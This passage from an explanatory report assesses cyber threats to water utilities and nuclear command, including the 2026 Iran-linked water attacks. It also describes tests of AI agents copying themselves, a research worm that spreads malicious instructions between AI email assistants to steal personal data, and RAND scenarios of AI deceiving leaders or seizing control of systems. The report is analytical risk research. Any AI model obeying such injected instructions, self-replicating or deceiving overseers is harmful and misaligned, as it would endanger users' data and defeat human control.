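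Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of copying themselves in the real world. The models had particular trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. Both experiments used models that are now well out of date, so they are better evidence of what agents could already do by early 2025 than of what they can't do now. It is also easier to do the parts separately than to do them all in order, as AISI found when it tested models on both short hacking problems and cyber ranges.

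A worm can spread through AI systems without copying a whole model. In *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built a set of malicious instructions that spread from one AI email assistant to another and could steal personal data on the way. They tested it only on assistants they had set up themselves. Such a worm is small and needs no powerful hardware of its own, so it avoids one of the main obstacles to a self-copying agent. But it can spread only where AI assistants are already running and accept the instructions, so it couldn't infect the simple controller that switches a town's pump.

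## Water systems

Hackers have interfered with working water systems several times since 2000, and in July 2026 they did so in many American towns within a few days. Nuclear command and biological laboratories have no comparable public record, so water is the best of the three targets for comparing what attackers have achieved with what people fear. The attacks have fallen far short of those fears, and no confirmed attack is known to have poisoned anyone.

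### From the source to the tap

A town takes its water from a river, a reservoir or wells, and pumps carry it to a treatment plant. To treat river water, the plant usually adds a chemical that makes fine dirt clump together, lets the clumps settle, filters the water through sand or a similar material, and adds chlorine or another disinfectant to kill germs. Well water may need only the disinfectant. Many plants also make the water less acidic so that it won't corrode the pipes. More pumps lift the treated water into tanks on towers or hills, and gravity pushes it through the mains to people's taps. Used water flows through sewers to a separate treatment plant, and pumping stations raise it wherever the ground doesn't slope the right way.

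Computers can run almost all of a water system. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) start pumps, open valves and set the dose of each chemical, while sensors measure tank levels, pressure, chlorine and acidity. A village with one well may have a single PLC, but a city may have hundreds, many of them at unstaffed pumping stations far from the treatment plant.

An intruder's options depend on which device they reach. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an alert by the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about the July attacks, distinguishes PLCs that control equipment from those that only monitor it. Losing a monitoring device leaves staff unable to see part of the system, but the pumps keep running.

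Some operators have chosen not to use remote technology. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin (2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*) that he had kept it out of his own system because he thought securing it would take too much time, money and expertise.

### Features that limit the harm

Stored water gives staff time to respond. Americans each use roughly 300 litres a day at home, so a town of 1,700 people uses about 510,000 litres a day. A full 400,000-litre tank could supply the town for about 19 hours with the pumps off, or 38 hours if people halved their use. The real margin would be smaller, because the tank may not be full when the pumps stop and firefighters may need some of the water.

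Physical limits make it difficult to poison a town by hacking its water plant. A hacker can misuse only the chemicals the plant already holds, and these are diluted in a very large volume of water. The dosing pumps also have a maximum rate. If a pump can deliver at most three times the normal dose, a command for a hundred times the dose will still deliver only three times. This protection is weaker at plants whose pumps are much larger than needed.

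Staff also take water samples by hand, which a hacker can't alter remotely, while sensors check chlorine and acidity continuously. But laboratory tests for bacteria take about a day, so they are better at limiting an outbreak than at preventing one. In a 1993 outbreak that involved no attacker, a parasite got through one of Milwaukee's water treatment plants. About 400,000 people fell ill and dozens died, most of whom had weakened immune systems. Officials recognised the outbreak only after many people were already sick.

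Manual fallback depends on having enough people. One operator can work a stopped pump by hand, but can't work ten pumps at different sites at once. Cavendish, a small town in Vermont, has two water and wastewater operators. One of them, Chris Hughes, told McLaughlin that he was "the only door" between the Iranians and the town's water.

### Attempts at poisoning

An attack on a water utility could poison people, lower water pressure, release sewage or cut off the supply. Poisoning is the most frightening of these outcomes, but the evidence for it is the weakest.

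Writers most often cite the case of Oldsmar, a Florida town of about 15,000 people. In February 2021 an operator at its treatment plant saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, rise more than a hundredfold. Plants use small amounts of lye to reduce acidity, but large amounts burn. The operator immediately restored the setting. The county sheriff, who announced the incident as a hack, said the water would have taken more than a day to reach anyone and that sensors would have detected the change first.

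Two years later, Oldsmar's former city manager called the incident a "non-event" and said an employee had probably caused it by mistake. The FBI said it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion was responsible. The incident is still a useful example of safeguards working, but it is poor evidence that anyone has tried to poison a town by hacking its water system.

An incident in Israel is better evidence of intent. *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists an April 2020 attempt to raise chlorine levels in Israel's water among Iran's cyberattacks. Israel reported no harm to its supply. Some operators, including Hughes, think it would be difficult to poison water remotely.

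### Sewage, overflowing tanks and lost pressure

Sewage release has the best-documented single case, because it ended in a criminal conviction. In 2000 a man who had worked for the company that installed the sewage controls in Maroochy Shire, Australia, repeatedly interfered with the pumping stations after the local council turned him down for a job. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, waterways and the grounds of a hotel. The sewage killed marine life and turned a creek black, but no human deaths were reported. The attacker knew the equipment well and was the kind of disgruntled insider that worried Lahlou.

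Later attackers mostly caused less damage. CSIS's *The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* reports that Iranian hackers got into the systems of a small dam outside New York City in 2013, with minimal effect on its operation. In November 2023, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, a branch of its armed forces, defaced equipment at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, with anti-Israel messages. The attack caused no major disruption, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

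In January 2024, hackers made a water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, overflow for about half an hour or more before staff took manual control. A pro-Russian group published a video of the attack. In April 2025, hackers opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, releasing almost 500 litres a second for about four hours. The river could carry a far greater flow, and nobody was hurt. The head of Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers.

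All of these incidents had physical effects, except the New York break-in and perhaps Aliquippa, and they took much less preparation than Stuxnet. The attackers changed whatever they could reach, and the result depended largely on where the water went.

Loss of pressure has the most evidence behind it, because federal agencies recorded it in the July attacks. Water in a main normally pushes outwards, so a cracked pipe leaks clean water into the soil. When the pressure falls, untreated groundwater may seep into the pipe instead, according to the FBI and EPA. Utilities therefore tell people to boil their water after losing pressure, even if no test has found anything wrong, so a boil-water notice is a sign of possible rather than confirmed contamination.

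A complete loss of supply would be worse than suspect water, which people can boil. Toilets, hospitals and fire hydrants would also stop working properly. No cyberattack described here cut off a town's water for days.

### July 2026

The attacks came five months into a war between the United States and Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that intruders had been getting into American water and energy systems since shortly after the war began on 28 February. On 7 April, EPA (2026) and three other agencies warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were attacking equipment at drinking water and wastewater systems, and in some cases disrupting it. The agencies updated this warning on 22 July, and towns in Minnesota began to report problems on 26 July.

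On 27 July, an operator in Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,700 people, found that the water treatment plant's pump was not working. The city took the plant offline, asked residents to save water and supplied them from a storage tank. Workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours. Maple Plain, also in Minnesota, briefly declared a state of emergency.

The attacks barely affected service in other towns. DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack* reports that the township could no longer monitor its systems remotely but kept both services running. This was probably typical of Michigan, since a state official says in Casey's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026) that all nine affected systems there continued to operate safely.

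The most serious attack was in Georgia. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) says that attackers there locked operators out and shut down a pump station, which lowered the water pressure and raised the risk of contamination. This appears to be the failure in Clayton County, near Atlanta, where officials issued a short boil-water notice. The article summarises a CSIS study, *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026), which rated the severity of the Georgia attack as medium and all the others as medium-low or low.

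The known extent of the campaign kept growing:

| Date (2026) | What was counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | States with incidents reported to the FBI (FBI and EPA) | At least 7 |
| Early August | States with reported attacks, according to officials | At least 12 |
| 18 August | Attacks in the CSIS study, as listed by Small Wars Journal | 55 in 9 states |
| Late August | Internet-exposed water-sector systems targeted in July | More than 100 |
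| 9 December | US water treatment facilities compromised over the summer | Hundreds |

The August count of states comes from sources who spoke to CBS News for *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. The figure of more than 100 comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the government's civilian cyber defence agency. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* uses "utilities" in its headline where CISA used "systems", but one utility might have several exposed systems. CISA's figure covers systems that hackers targeted but did not necessarily get into.

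McLaughlin (2026), in *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds*, reports experts' latest findings that the hackers compromised hundreds of American water treatment facilities and hit thousands of industrial devices in more than two dozen countries. The campaign was much larger than it seemed in August. But most of the newly discovered cases had gone unreported for months, which suggests they caused little or no visible disruption.

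In late July, Lyngaas wrote in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states* that no contamination had been reported. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI likewise found in *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* that officials had no evidence that drinking water was unsafe, although some facilities had lost pressure or flooded. CISA (2026) reported that some utilities had to operate manually for a sustained period and that the attackers were targeting utilities of every size.

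Robert Lee of Dragos could not recall so many targets suffering operational effects at once. On the severity scale used earlier, the campaign reached many regions, as a catastrophe might, but its death toll and duration were those of a local outage. An important reason deaths and duration stayed at that level was that utilities could fall back on manual operation. The FBI and EPA list this ability among the factors that determined how badly a utility was affected.

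### Who was responsible

Investigators suspected Iran almost at once, and on 30 July the Washington Examiner's *Officials say Iran was likely behind cyberattack targeting Minnesota water systems* (2026) reported their preliminary conclusion that Iranian hackers were probably responsible. The security firm Tenable said the attacks resembled the work of CyberAv3ngers, the group behind the Aliquippa attack, but did not attribute them to any group. The US government considers CyberAv3ngers a front for Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

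Public statements about who was behind the attacks were less consistent. President Trump blamed Minnesota's government, and the FBI would not name a culprit. By 10 August, The Philadelphia Inquirer was reporting that US intelligence agencies blamed the Revolutionary Guard for the Minnesota campaign (*Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks*, 2026). Two days later, McLaughlin wrote that the government had still not officially said who was responsible.

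In *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the April warning as updated just before the July wave, the agencies attribute the earlier attacks to a group affiliated with Iran and say that it aimed to cause disruption in the United States. The July attacks resemble the earlier ones, which makes Iranian responsibility likely, but the formal attribution does not cover them. In late November, *Nearly 100 small water utilities seek free cybersecurity monitoring* (2026), an automated news digest from Industrial Cyber Brief, still described the July attacks as "suspected Iran-linked".

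It is unclear whether anyone has claimed responsibility for the attacks. CSIS says that CyberAv3ngers did, but McLaughlin reported on 12 August that neither the group nor the Iranian government had taken credit. The group may have claimed them after that date. A claim would still be weak evidence that the group was responsible, because CSIS also notes that Iranian groups exaggerate their attacks to get attention.

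Small Wars Journal gives two possible explanations for the limited damage from the July attacks. Iran may have held back while showing what it could do, in order to deter American attacks, or it may have done about as much as it could. If it held back, the attacks are a poor guide to the worst it could do. Alex Orleans of the security firm Sublime Security told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Iran generally aims more for psychological effects than for outright destruction, which favours the first explanation. But the attackers mostly went after easy targets, and nothing public shows that they could have caused much greater harm.

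The concentration of attacks in Minnesota, which had 36 of the 55 in the CSIS study (65%), is also hard to interpret. An article in Small Wars Journal suggests that the hackers chose the state because of its importance in that year's elections. A simpler possibility is that the victims shared contractors. The FBI and EPA noticed that outside contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, so a method that worked on one could work on others. If a few contractors served many Minnesota towns, the cluster might have had nothing to do with politics, and differences between sites would protect small utilities less than they protect large factories.

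### Two separate claims about AI

By mid-August, nobody had publicly reported evidence that the July attackers used AI. The alerts from CISA and from the FBI and EPA, both dated 30 July, describe the attacks without mentioning it. The attackers may still have used AI to prepare, since investigators often can't tell how somebody wrote a program or learned about a device. But they didn't need it, because McLaughlin describes their targets as devices open to the internet with little or no protection, which human hackers have been finding and disrupting for years.

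The evidence of AI use comes from a different warning. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), published on 19 August, reported that hackers were using AI to write scripts for attacking Siemens controllers. The six sectors the hackers targeted most were water, energy, chemicals, food and agriculture, manufacturing and commercial buildings.

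The agencies thought the hackers were mainly studying their targets and developing the ability to disrupt them later. They did not identify the hackers, count the victims or report any physical effect. They list harms that an attack could cause, including damaged equipment and failures that spread to other systems. The agencies describe AI as a tool for writing programs but do not describe AI agents choosing targets or conducting intrusions by themselves, so the warning is weaker evidence for autonomous attacks than the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed.

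It is still strong evidence that people are using AI to prepare real attacks on industrial equipment. The NSA and FBI, which have intelligence that outsiders can't see, called the danger "not a theoretical risk". They also concluded that AI greatly reduces the expertise and time needed to write working attack programs. Forescout's experiment with Claude also suggests this, although its researchers still had to guide the model.

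Some reporting has not clearly distinguished the two campaigns. In *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, Sabin (2026) wrote that the AI-generated script targeted a device that had played a key role in the attacks on water systems. PLCs in general had played that role, but the FBI and EPA had seen the July attacks only on controllers from a different manufacturer. In *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, Greig (2026) reports that federal agencies had named both manufacturers in July when they warned about hackers affiliated with Iran. The same people could therefore be behind both campaigns, but no public evidence establishes that they are.

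Experts disagree about how close this kind of preparation is to an attack. Brian Proctor, who runs Frenos, told Greig that the activity was the first half of an operation to cause physical effects, and that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done". That may be right for attacks like those in July, which caused disruption just by locking out the operators, but it is less convincing for poisoning or lasting damage, which would take far more knowledge of the site. The experts Sabin interviewed were more cautious. Like Koch, they thought AI saves attackers time and reduces the expertise they need, but doesn't fundamentally change how they break in.

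Hackers reached hundreds of facilities in a single summer without any known help from AI, so it already takes few resources to attack many poorly protected utilities. This suggests that AI would make the most difference if it let the same attackers get into better-protected utilities or cause longer outages that staff could not fix by hand.

### How many systems are exposed

The United States has 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. Many serve places such as schools and campsites. About 50,000 are community systems, which supply people where they live, and 91% of those serve small and rural communities, according to Industrial Cyber Brief. Even 500 compromised facilities would equal only about 1% of the number of community systems.

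The number of water systems attacked is a poor guide to the number of people at risk. According to the EPA, fewer than a tenth of community water systems supply about four-fifths of the people served by such systems. A campaign could therefore hit thousands of small utilities and affect fewer people than a long failure in a few large cities. Small utilities are easier targets, partly because they have fewer staff, but large cities have more equipment to protect.

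Inspections suggest that poor security is common. In May 2024 the EPA announced that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating basic Safe Drinking Water Act requirements for risk assessments and emergency plans. Some also had serious security weaknesses. A utility could fail because its paperwork was incomplete, so the 70% does not measure how many utilities hackers could break into. The inspected systems also may not have been typical.

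A scan published that November measured exposure more directly. The EPA's inspector general, who audits the agency, had 1,062 drinking water systems serving about 193 million people checked from outside for visible weaknesses. The scan found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 systems (9%), which were larger than average for the group and served about 27 million people (14%). It did not test whether an intruder could reach the pumps through those weaknesses, many of which may have been in office computer systems.

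Utilities may also be exposed without knowing it. CISA warned in July that even utilities with good security should check their connections to the internet, because suppliers and contractors sometimes install equipment that never appears in the utility's records. Routine security scans can also miss this equipment.

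## Nuclear command and control

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and they guard their control systems far more closely than towns guard their water plants. But a single mistaken launch could meet Posner's standard for a catastrophe, so an attacker would not need to succeed at hundreds of sites. Unlike water systems, nuclear control systems have no public record of attacks, so the evidence consists mostly of accidents, audits and arguments about how leaders would behave in a crisis.

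### From warning sensors to weapons

*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) points out that a nuclear weapon alone does not deter anyone. A network of people and machines has to connect it to the sensors that would detect an attack and to the leaders who would decide how to respond.

In the United States, nuclear command and control begins with satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch and radars that track the missile in flight. Computers combine the readings, and officers assess whether the attack is real. *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (Unal and Lewis, 2018) explains that at least two independent sources, such as satellites and radar, must confirm an event that might call for a nuclear response. The president then confers with senior officials and commanders and decides what to do. A launch order goes out as a coded message over several kinds of communication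 link. Crews check the codes to confirm that the order is genuine, and at least two people must act together to carry it out.

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and less if a submarine launches it from nearby. Detection, assessment and the conference use up much of that time, so the president may have only a few minutes to decide.

Nuclear weapons must always work when a leader properly orders their use, and nobody must ever be able to use them otherwise. American University's *Book Review* of Herbert Lin's *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* calls these conflicting demands the always/never dilemma. Suppose each officer had a 1% chance of launching without a valid order and a 1% chance of failing to launch with one. Requiring two officers to agree would cut the chance of a wrongful launch from 1% to 0.01% but raise the chance that a valid order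 failed to about 2% (1 − 0.99<sup>2</sup>). Computer security involves the same trade-off, because every extra check that stops an intruder can also delay a crew.

In *Hacking the Bomb* (2018), the political scientist Andrew Futter distinguishes between hacking to enable a nuclear launch and hacking to disable one. An attacker might enable a launch by forging an order, or by creating a false warning that leads a leader to give one. An attacker might disable a launch by cutting communications. Even an intruder with neither aim is dangerous, because a government that finds one in its command system may conclude that a rival is preparing a first strike.

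### False alarms and how staff caught them

*Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018), a report for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reviews the danger of cyberattacks on nuclear weapons systems. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer knew of no publicly disclosed attack on such a system at the time, so they relied on accidents that resembled what an attacker might do.

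In November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a large Soviet attack. Somebody had loaded a training exercise into the live system by mistake. Fighter planes took off, but officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and recognised the alarm as false within minutes. In June 1980 the screens again showed incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines before officers confirmed that the sensors had detected no attack. Engineers later traced the fault to a computer chip.

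Both faults were in the computers that handled the warnings. The sensors were working normally, so staff could identify the false alarms by checking the original readings. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 was harder to resolve because a satellite system had itself misidentified sunlight reflected off clouds as missiles. Stanislav Petrov had to make his judgement before radar could confirm it.

Using more than one kind of sensor protects very strongly against false alarms if the sensors fail independently, which is why engineers worry so much about shared components. As an invented example, suppose that satellites and radar each gave a false alarm on one day in a thousand. By chance alone, both would do so on the same day about once in a million days, or once every 2,700 years. But if they shared a component that failed on one day in 10,000 and made both appear to show an attack, matching false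 alarms would occur about once every 27 years.

The people involved in these accidents doubted their screens and checked, which is reassuring, but the accidents are weaker evidence of what would happen in an attack. The faulty chip in 1980 produced numbers that made little sense, whereas someone trying to deceive NORAD would presumably try to make the warning believable. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) argues that anything that has happened by mistake is at least technically possible on purpose, but adds that a real attacker would find it very hard to gather the intelligence, plan the operation and avoid discovery.

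### An unauthorised launch

The fear that a hacker could launch a missile predates widespread use of the internet. After watching the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a teenager nearly starts a nuclear war by hacking into NORAD, President Reagan reportedly asked whether this could really happen. According to Gartzke and Lindsay, his top military officer replied that "the problem is much worse than you think". The reviews that followed led to a national policy on computer security.

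Specialists nevertheless consider a forged launch order one of the less likely dangers. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer rate it less credible than their other scenarios, though they think the risk could grow. Unal (2018) writes in *Cyber Armageddon* that an attack on nuclear weapons systems would take "extraordinary state-level capabilities", including access to closed networks. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear War*, the Munk School's summary of his essay, Lindsay says the difficulty of getting remote access to these systems and secretly controlling them "cannot be overstated".

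Few of the actors who might be able to launch another country's missiles through a cyberattack would want to. A state that launched a rival's missiles could become their target, or start a war that it could not stay out of. A terrorist group might welcome such a war but lacks a state's resources. AI agents could give small groups more skill, as they seem to be doing for ordinary intrusions. But these groups would still need a route into networks that normally have no outside connection, and crews are trained to reject any order that doesn't match their codes.

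Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer give more weight to the theft of a weapon by people who have disabled a base's security systems. They cite the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, when a base that stored American nuclear weapons lost power and the Turkish authorities detained its commander. No weapon went missing, and no hacking was involved. Such a theft would also need armed people at the base, so an AI agent could only assist.

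The danger would be greater in a state that had taken people out of the chain. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimetr that could enable a launch after an attack had killed the country's leaders. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, describes it in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) as semi-automated, because once someone had activated it and certain conditions were met, it needed no further action by the leadership. A crew still had to carry out the launch, according to a retired Russian colonel whom Unal and Lewis cite. The "cyber dead hand" that Dubber and Lazar fear would have no such crew.

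### A false warning

An attacker who faked a warning would not need launch codes, because the president would give a genuine order. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer describe a scenario that they say could "absolutely" happen. On a night of high tension with Russia, screens suddenly show many incoming missiles. The president knows that hackers may have faked the warning but has no time to find out.

They think the most plausible culprit is a non-state group or a third country. This fits the incentives, since a state that faked its own attack would invite retaliation against itself. But it fits less well with Unal's judgement that only a state could manage such an attack. A third country with a capable intelligence service might have both the skill and a motive, although it would risk the war spreading to its own territory.

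The pressure to respond comes largely from land-based missiles. Their positions are known, so an enemy could destroy them in their silos, and a president who waits for certainty may lose them. But the United States also hides nuclear-armed submarines at sea. These would survive a first strike, so a president can wait and still retaliate. That is a strong reason to doubt that a false warning would automatically lead to war, though it applies less to states with small arsenals or few submarines. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer therefore recommend finding ways to give leaders more time.

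AI could make false warnings more or less likely. Long thinks that it could improve early warning by comparing new readings with data from past launches, and that the risk of AI causing a false alarm is probably modest compared with the risk in the present system, which is already highly automated. This view is reasonable for accidental errors, but deliberate deception is a separate problem because historical data contain few or no examples of a skilled enemy trying to fool the system. The experts at a February 2026 roundtable described by the Federation of American Scientists therefore wanted evaluators to test any such AI for resistance to manipulation as well as for ordinary reliability.

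According to Axios, former US cyber director Chris Inglis worries about a world in which AI both carries out cyberattacks and detects them, then passes its conclusions to human leaders. Those leaders would be relying on one machine's interpretation of what another had done.

A false warning is more plausible than a forged order, because it only has to mislead people for a few minutes. To cause a nuclear war, the warning would still have to get past independent sensors and officers who know about the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and then persuade a leader to act at once. In peacetime, a large surprise attack would seem so unlikely that most leaders would probably look for an error, but they might not during a war between nuclear powers.

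### Severed communications

In October 2010 a US Air Force base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 of the country's 450 land-based nuclear missiles for about 45 minutes. Staff noticed immediately because the missiles stopped transmitting their status. The cause was a hardware failure, and the Air Force said it could still have launched the missiles remotely from an aircraft.

The incident is good evidence that one fault can affect many weapons at once, and that a backup existed. Losing contact with weapons does not launch them, but it threatens the "always" half of the dilemma. The danger is how a government reacts when it fears that it may soon be unable to retaliate. During a confrontation, an unexplained outage that would otherwise be treated as a maintenance problem might look like the first move in an attack.

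Leaders also need to talk to the other side. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer describe a scenario in which Russian commanders try to ask their American counterparts whether a warning is real, but the lines are down. They also note that the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid disrupted the power company's telephone lines, so customers could not report the blackout. A government has more ways to make contact than a utility's customers do, including embassies and allies, but few are fast enough for a crisis that lasts minutes.

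Loss of contact with nuclear forces is probably the easiest of the four dangers to cause, at least in part. These forces depend on some systems that the military doesn't control, such as the civilian electricity grid, and attackers have already caused blackouts. Complete loss of contact is much less likely, because the United States can send orders by landline, radio and satellite, and an attacker would have to block all three at the same time. AI agents might make it easier to attack several systems at once, but no published test has measured this against military communications.

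### An intrusion that looks like preparation for war

Many warning and communication systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A satellite that would detect a nuclear attack may also detect the short-range missiles used in a conventional war, which gives even an enemy with no nuclear plans a reason to attack it. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) calls this overlap entanglement and describes three ways it could lead to nuclear war.

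The most familiar escalation risk is crisis instability, in which a state uses its nuclear forces first because it fears losing them. Acton adds "misinterpreted warning", in which a state believes that an attack on systems shared by its nuclear and conventional forces is the start of a nuclear attack, when the enemy only wanted an advantage in the conventional war. In his third case, the "damage-limitation window", a state fears that it is losing the sensors it would need to limit the damage from a nuclear strike, and feels pressure to act while it still can, even if it does not expect a strike immediately.

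Hacking makes misreading an opponent's intentions more likely because spying and sabotage can begin with the same intrusion. The owner of a bombed radar station knows that someone attacked it, but an owner who finds an intruder in the station's network can't easily tell whether the intruder wants to copy files or disable the radar later. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) concentrates on conventional wars, in which attacks on systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces would also weaken nuclear command. Wars between nuclear powers are rare, so this condition is seldom met. Because almost everyone debating the risk had been American, the Carnegie Endowment had Russian and Chinese teams study it too.

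Gartzke and Lindsay think a secret intrusion could be more dangerous than one that the victim discovers. Nuclear deterrence works partly because states can show off their weapons without making them less effective, but a victim that learns of a hacker's access will remove it. Suppose one state has secretly disabled most of a rival's missiles. It puts the rival's chance of retaliating successfully at 10%, while the rival still puts it at 95%. Each expects the other to back down, and the attacker can't reveal the intrusion without losing its advantage. A victim that discovers the intrusion might panic, but Gartzke and Lindsay point out that it might also recognise its weakness and compromise.

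The wargame study *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) also found that the greater danger came from the attacker's side. Players who were overconfident in their ability to hack a rival's nuclear systems had an incentive to attack its nuclear forces more aggressively. Players who learned that their own systems were vulnerable had some incentive to let junior commanders or machines make launch decisions. The results support Gartzke and Lindsay's view that false certainty can be as dangerous as fear, though players may take risks in a wargame that real leaders would not.

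AI agents could worsen this fourth danger without reaching a weapon. If each intrusion that a government discovered during a crisis had a 1% chance of causing a serious misunderstanding, ten intrusions would cause at least one about 10% of the time, and a hundred would do so about 63% of the time. This calculation assumes that the intrusions are independent, which overstates the risk, because a government that found intruders every day would probably learn to treat them as routine. But agents have already probed a public website of the US Department of War, apparently while looking for published information. If an agent strayed into a more sensitive network during a confrontation, the victim might infer a motive that the agent never had.

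### Isolation, old hardware and human checks

Sceptics have good reason to think that nuclear command is much harder to hack than an office or a water plant, because designers keep its most important networks separate from the internet. The Oxford Research Group's *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2018) says that states isolate these systems where they can, but that there is a growing possibility that a sophisticated hacker could break in.

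Isolation is incomplete because equipment has to be built, repaired and updated. Unal and Lewis note that even submarines, often cited as the perfect example of an isolated system, spend time in port, where maintenance crews connect other equipment to them. A supplier may also deliver a component that someone has tampered with. These routes generally require patience, money and a person in the right place, so intelligence services are better able to use them than criminals or a stray AI agent.

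Old equipment can also be harder to hack. Until 2019, one system that sent messages to American nuclear forces ran on computers from the 1970s and loaded its data from eight-inch floppy disks. Few hackers know such equipment, and the system had no internet connection. But old hardware breaks down, and spare parts and people who understand it become scarce. Admiral Cecil Haney, then commander of US nuclear forces, told Congress in 2015 that the command systems still worked but that the risk was increasing as they aged.

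Human checks have the best record, since people caught every false alarm described above. Unal and Lewis also mention a US Navy procedure that requires submarine crews to validate an order that arrives at an unexpected time. But they warn that more automation could lead to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without questioning it. Staff who have seen a system work perfectly for years may be less likely to doubt it than the officers of 1979 were.

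Most of this evidence is American. Gartzke and Lindsay suspect that newer nuclear states such as North Korea are easier targets, and Unal and Lewis cite reports that the United States infiltrated North Korea's missile programme and caused tests to fail. Those reports concern test missiles, and some of the failures may have had ordinary engineering causes.

### What auditors found and what modernisation changes

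Official assessments of American systems have been less confident than the sceptics. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the country could not be sure its critical computer systems would work under attack by a sophisticated and well-funded opponent. The unclassified summary of a 2015 audit of nuclear command, which Gartzke and Lindsay quote, mentions "known capability gaps or deficiencies" but does not describe them. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear review, by contrast, called the command system "assured and effective". Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer reply that such a statement can be true only at the moment it is made.

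The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported in 2018 that testers had found serious weaknesses in nearly all the major weapon systems under development that they examined between 2012 and 2017. Two testers took full control of one system within a day. GAO did not name the systems, so the public can't tell whether any of them carried nuclear weapons. In 2022, GAO found that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which designs and maintains American warheads, had not fully adopted basic practices for managing cyber risk, including for computers in or connected to the weapons. GAO criticized NNSA's management of this risk but did not establish that an intruder could affect a warhead.

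The United States is now replacing much of this equipment. The Federation of American Scientists cites a projected cost of nearly $1 trillion over ten years to operate, maintain and modernise the whole nuclear arsenal, and says that new command systems may include commercial technology. Digital equipment is faster and easier to repair, but it adds more software, suppliers and connections. Futter recommends keeping nuclear systems simple, although most computer systems become more complex as they develop.

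According to American University's review, Lin suggests a partial solution in which operators run the old and new systems side by side for a time and compare them. The old system dates from before the age of hacking and is relatively hard to attack, so the comparison would help reveal mistakes in the new one. This would cost more and would work only as long as the old equipment did.

### The breach at the nuclear security agency

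In July 2025 hackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft SharePoint, a document-sharing program, to break into organisations around the world, including the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Because the NNSA is responsible for US nuclear warheads, some headlines made it sound as if the hackers had come close to the weapons.

The Department of Energy, the NNSA's parent agency, said the breach had affected a very small number of systems. Bloomberg, which first reported the breach, found no indication that the hackers had obtained sensitive or classified information. The NNSA's office network handles everyday documents and email, while classified work is done on separate networks. The NNSA also doesn't launch weapons. The armed forces operate the missiles, submarines and bombers, and a launch order comes from the president through military channels.

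An intruder in the office network would therefore still have to get through several other systems and at least one other organisation to launch a weapon. The breach could still help a foreign intelligence service, for example by revealing who works on what. It also shows that agencies with dangerous responsibilities use the same office software as everyone else. Like the scan of Taiwan's nuclear safety agency a year later, it provides little evidence about whether an attacker could gain control of weapons.

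### AI and the risk of extinction

Most work published on AI and nuclear weapons in 2025 and 2026 is about what would happen if governments put AI into their own command systems. Much less deals with AI agents attacking those systems from outside, and none of the agent tests described earlier involved nuclear command. If governments have run such tests, they have strong reasons to keep the results secret.

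A 2025 study by RAND, an American research organisation, covered both possibilities. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the three routes to nuclear war that it considered:

- A government deliberately gives AI a role in launch decisions.
- AI deceives leaders, either with propaganda about an enemy or with false technical data.
- AI takes control without authorisation, most likely through computer networks at a time when safeguards are weak.

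The researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction by any of these routes. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors, because people are too numerous and too widely spread. He adds that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity: the goal of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without human help.

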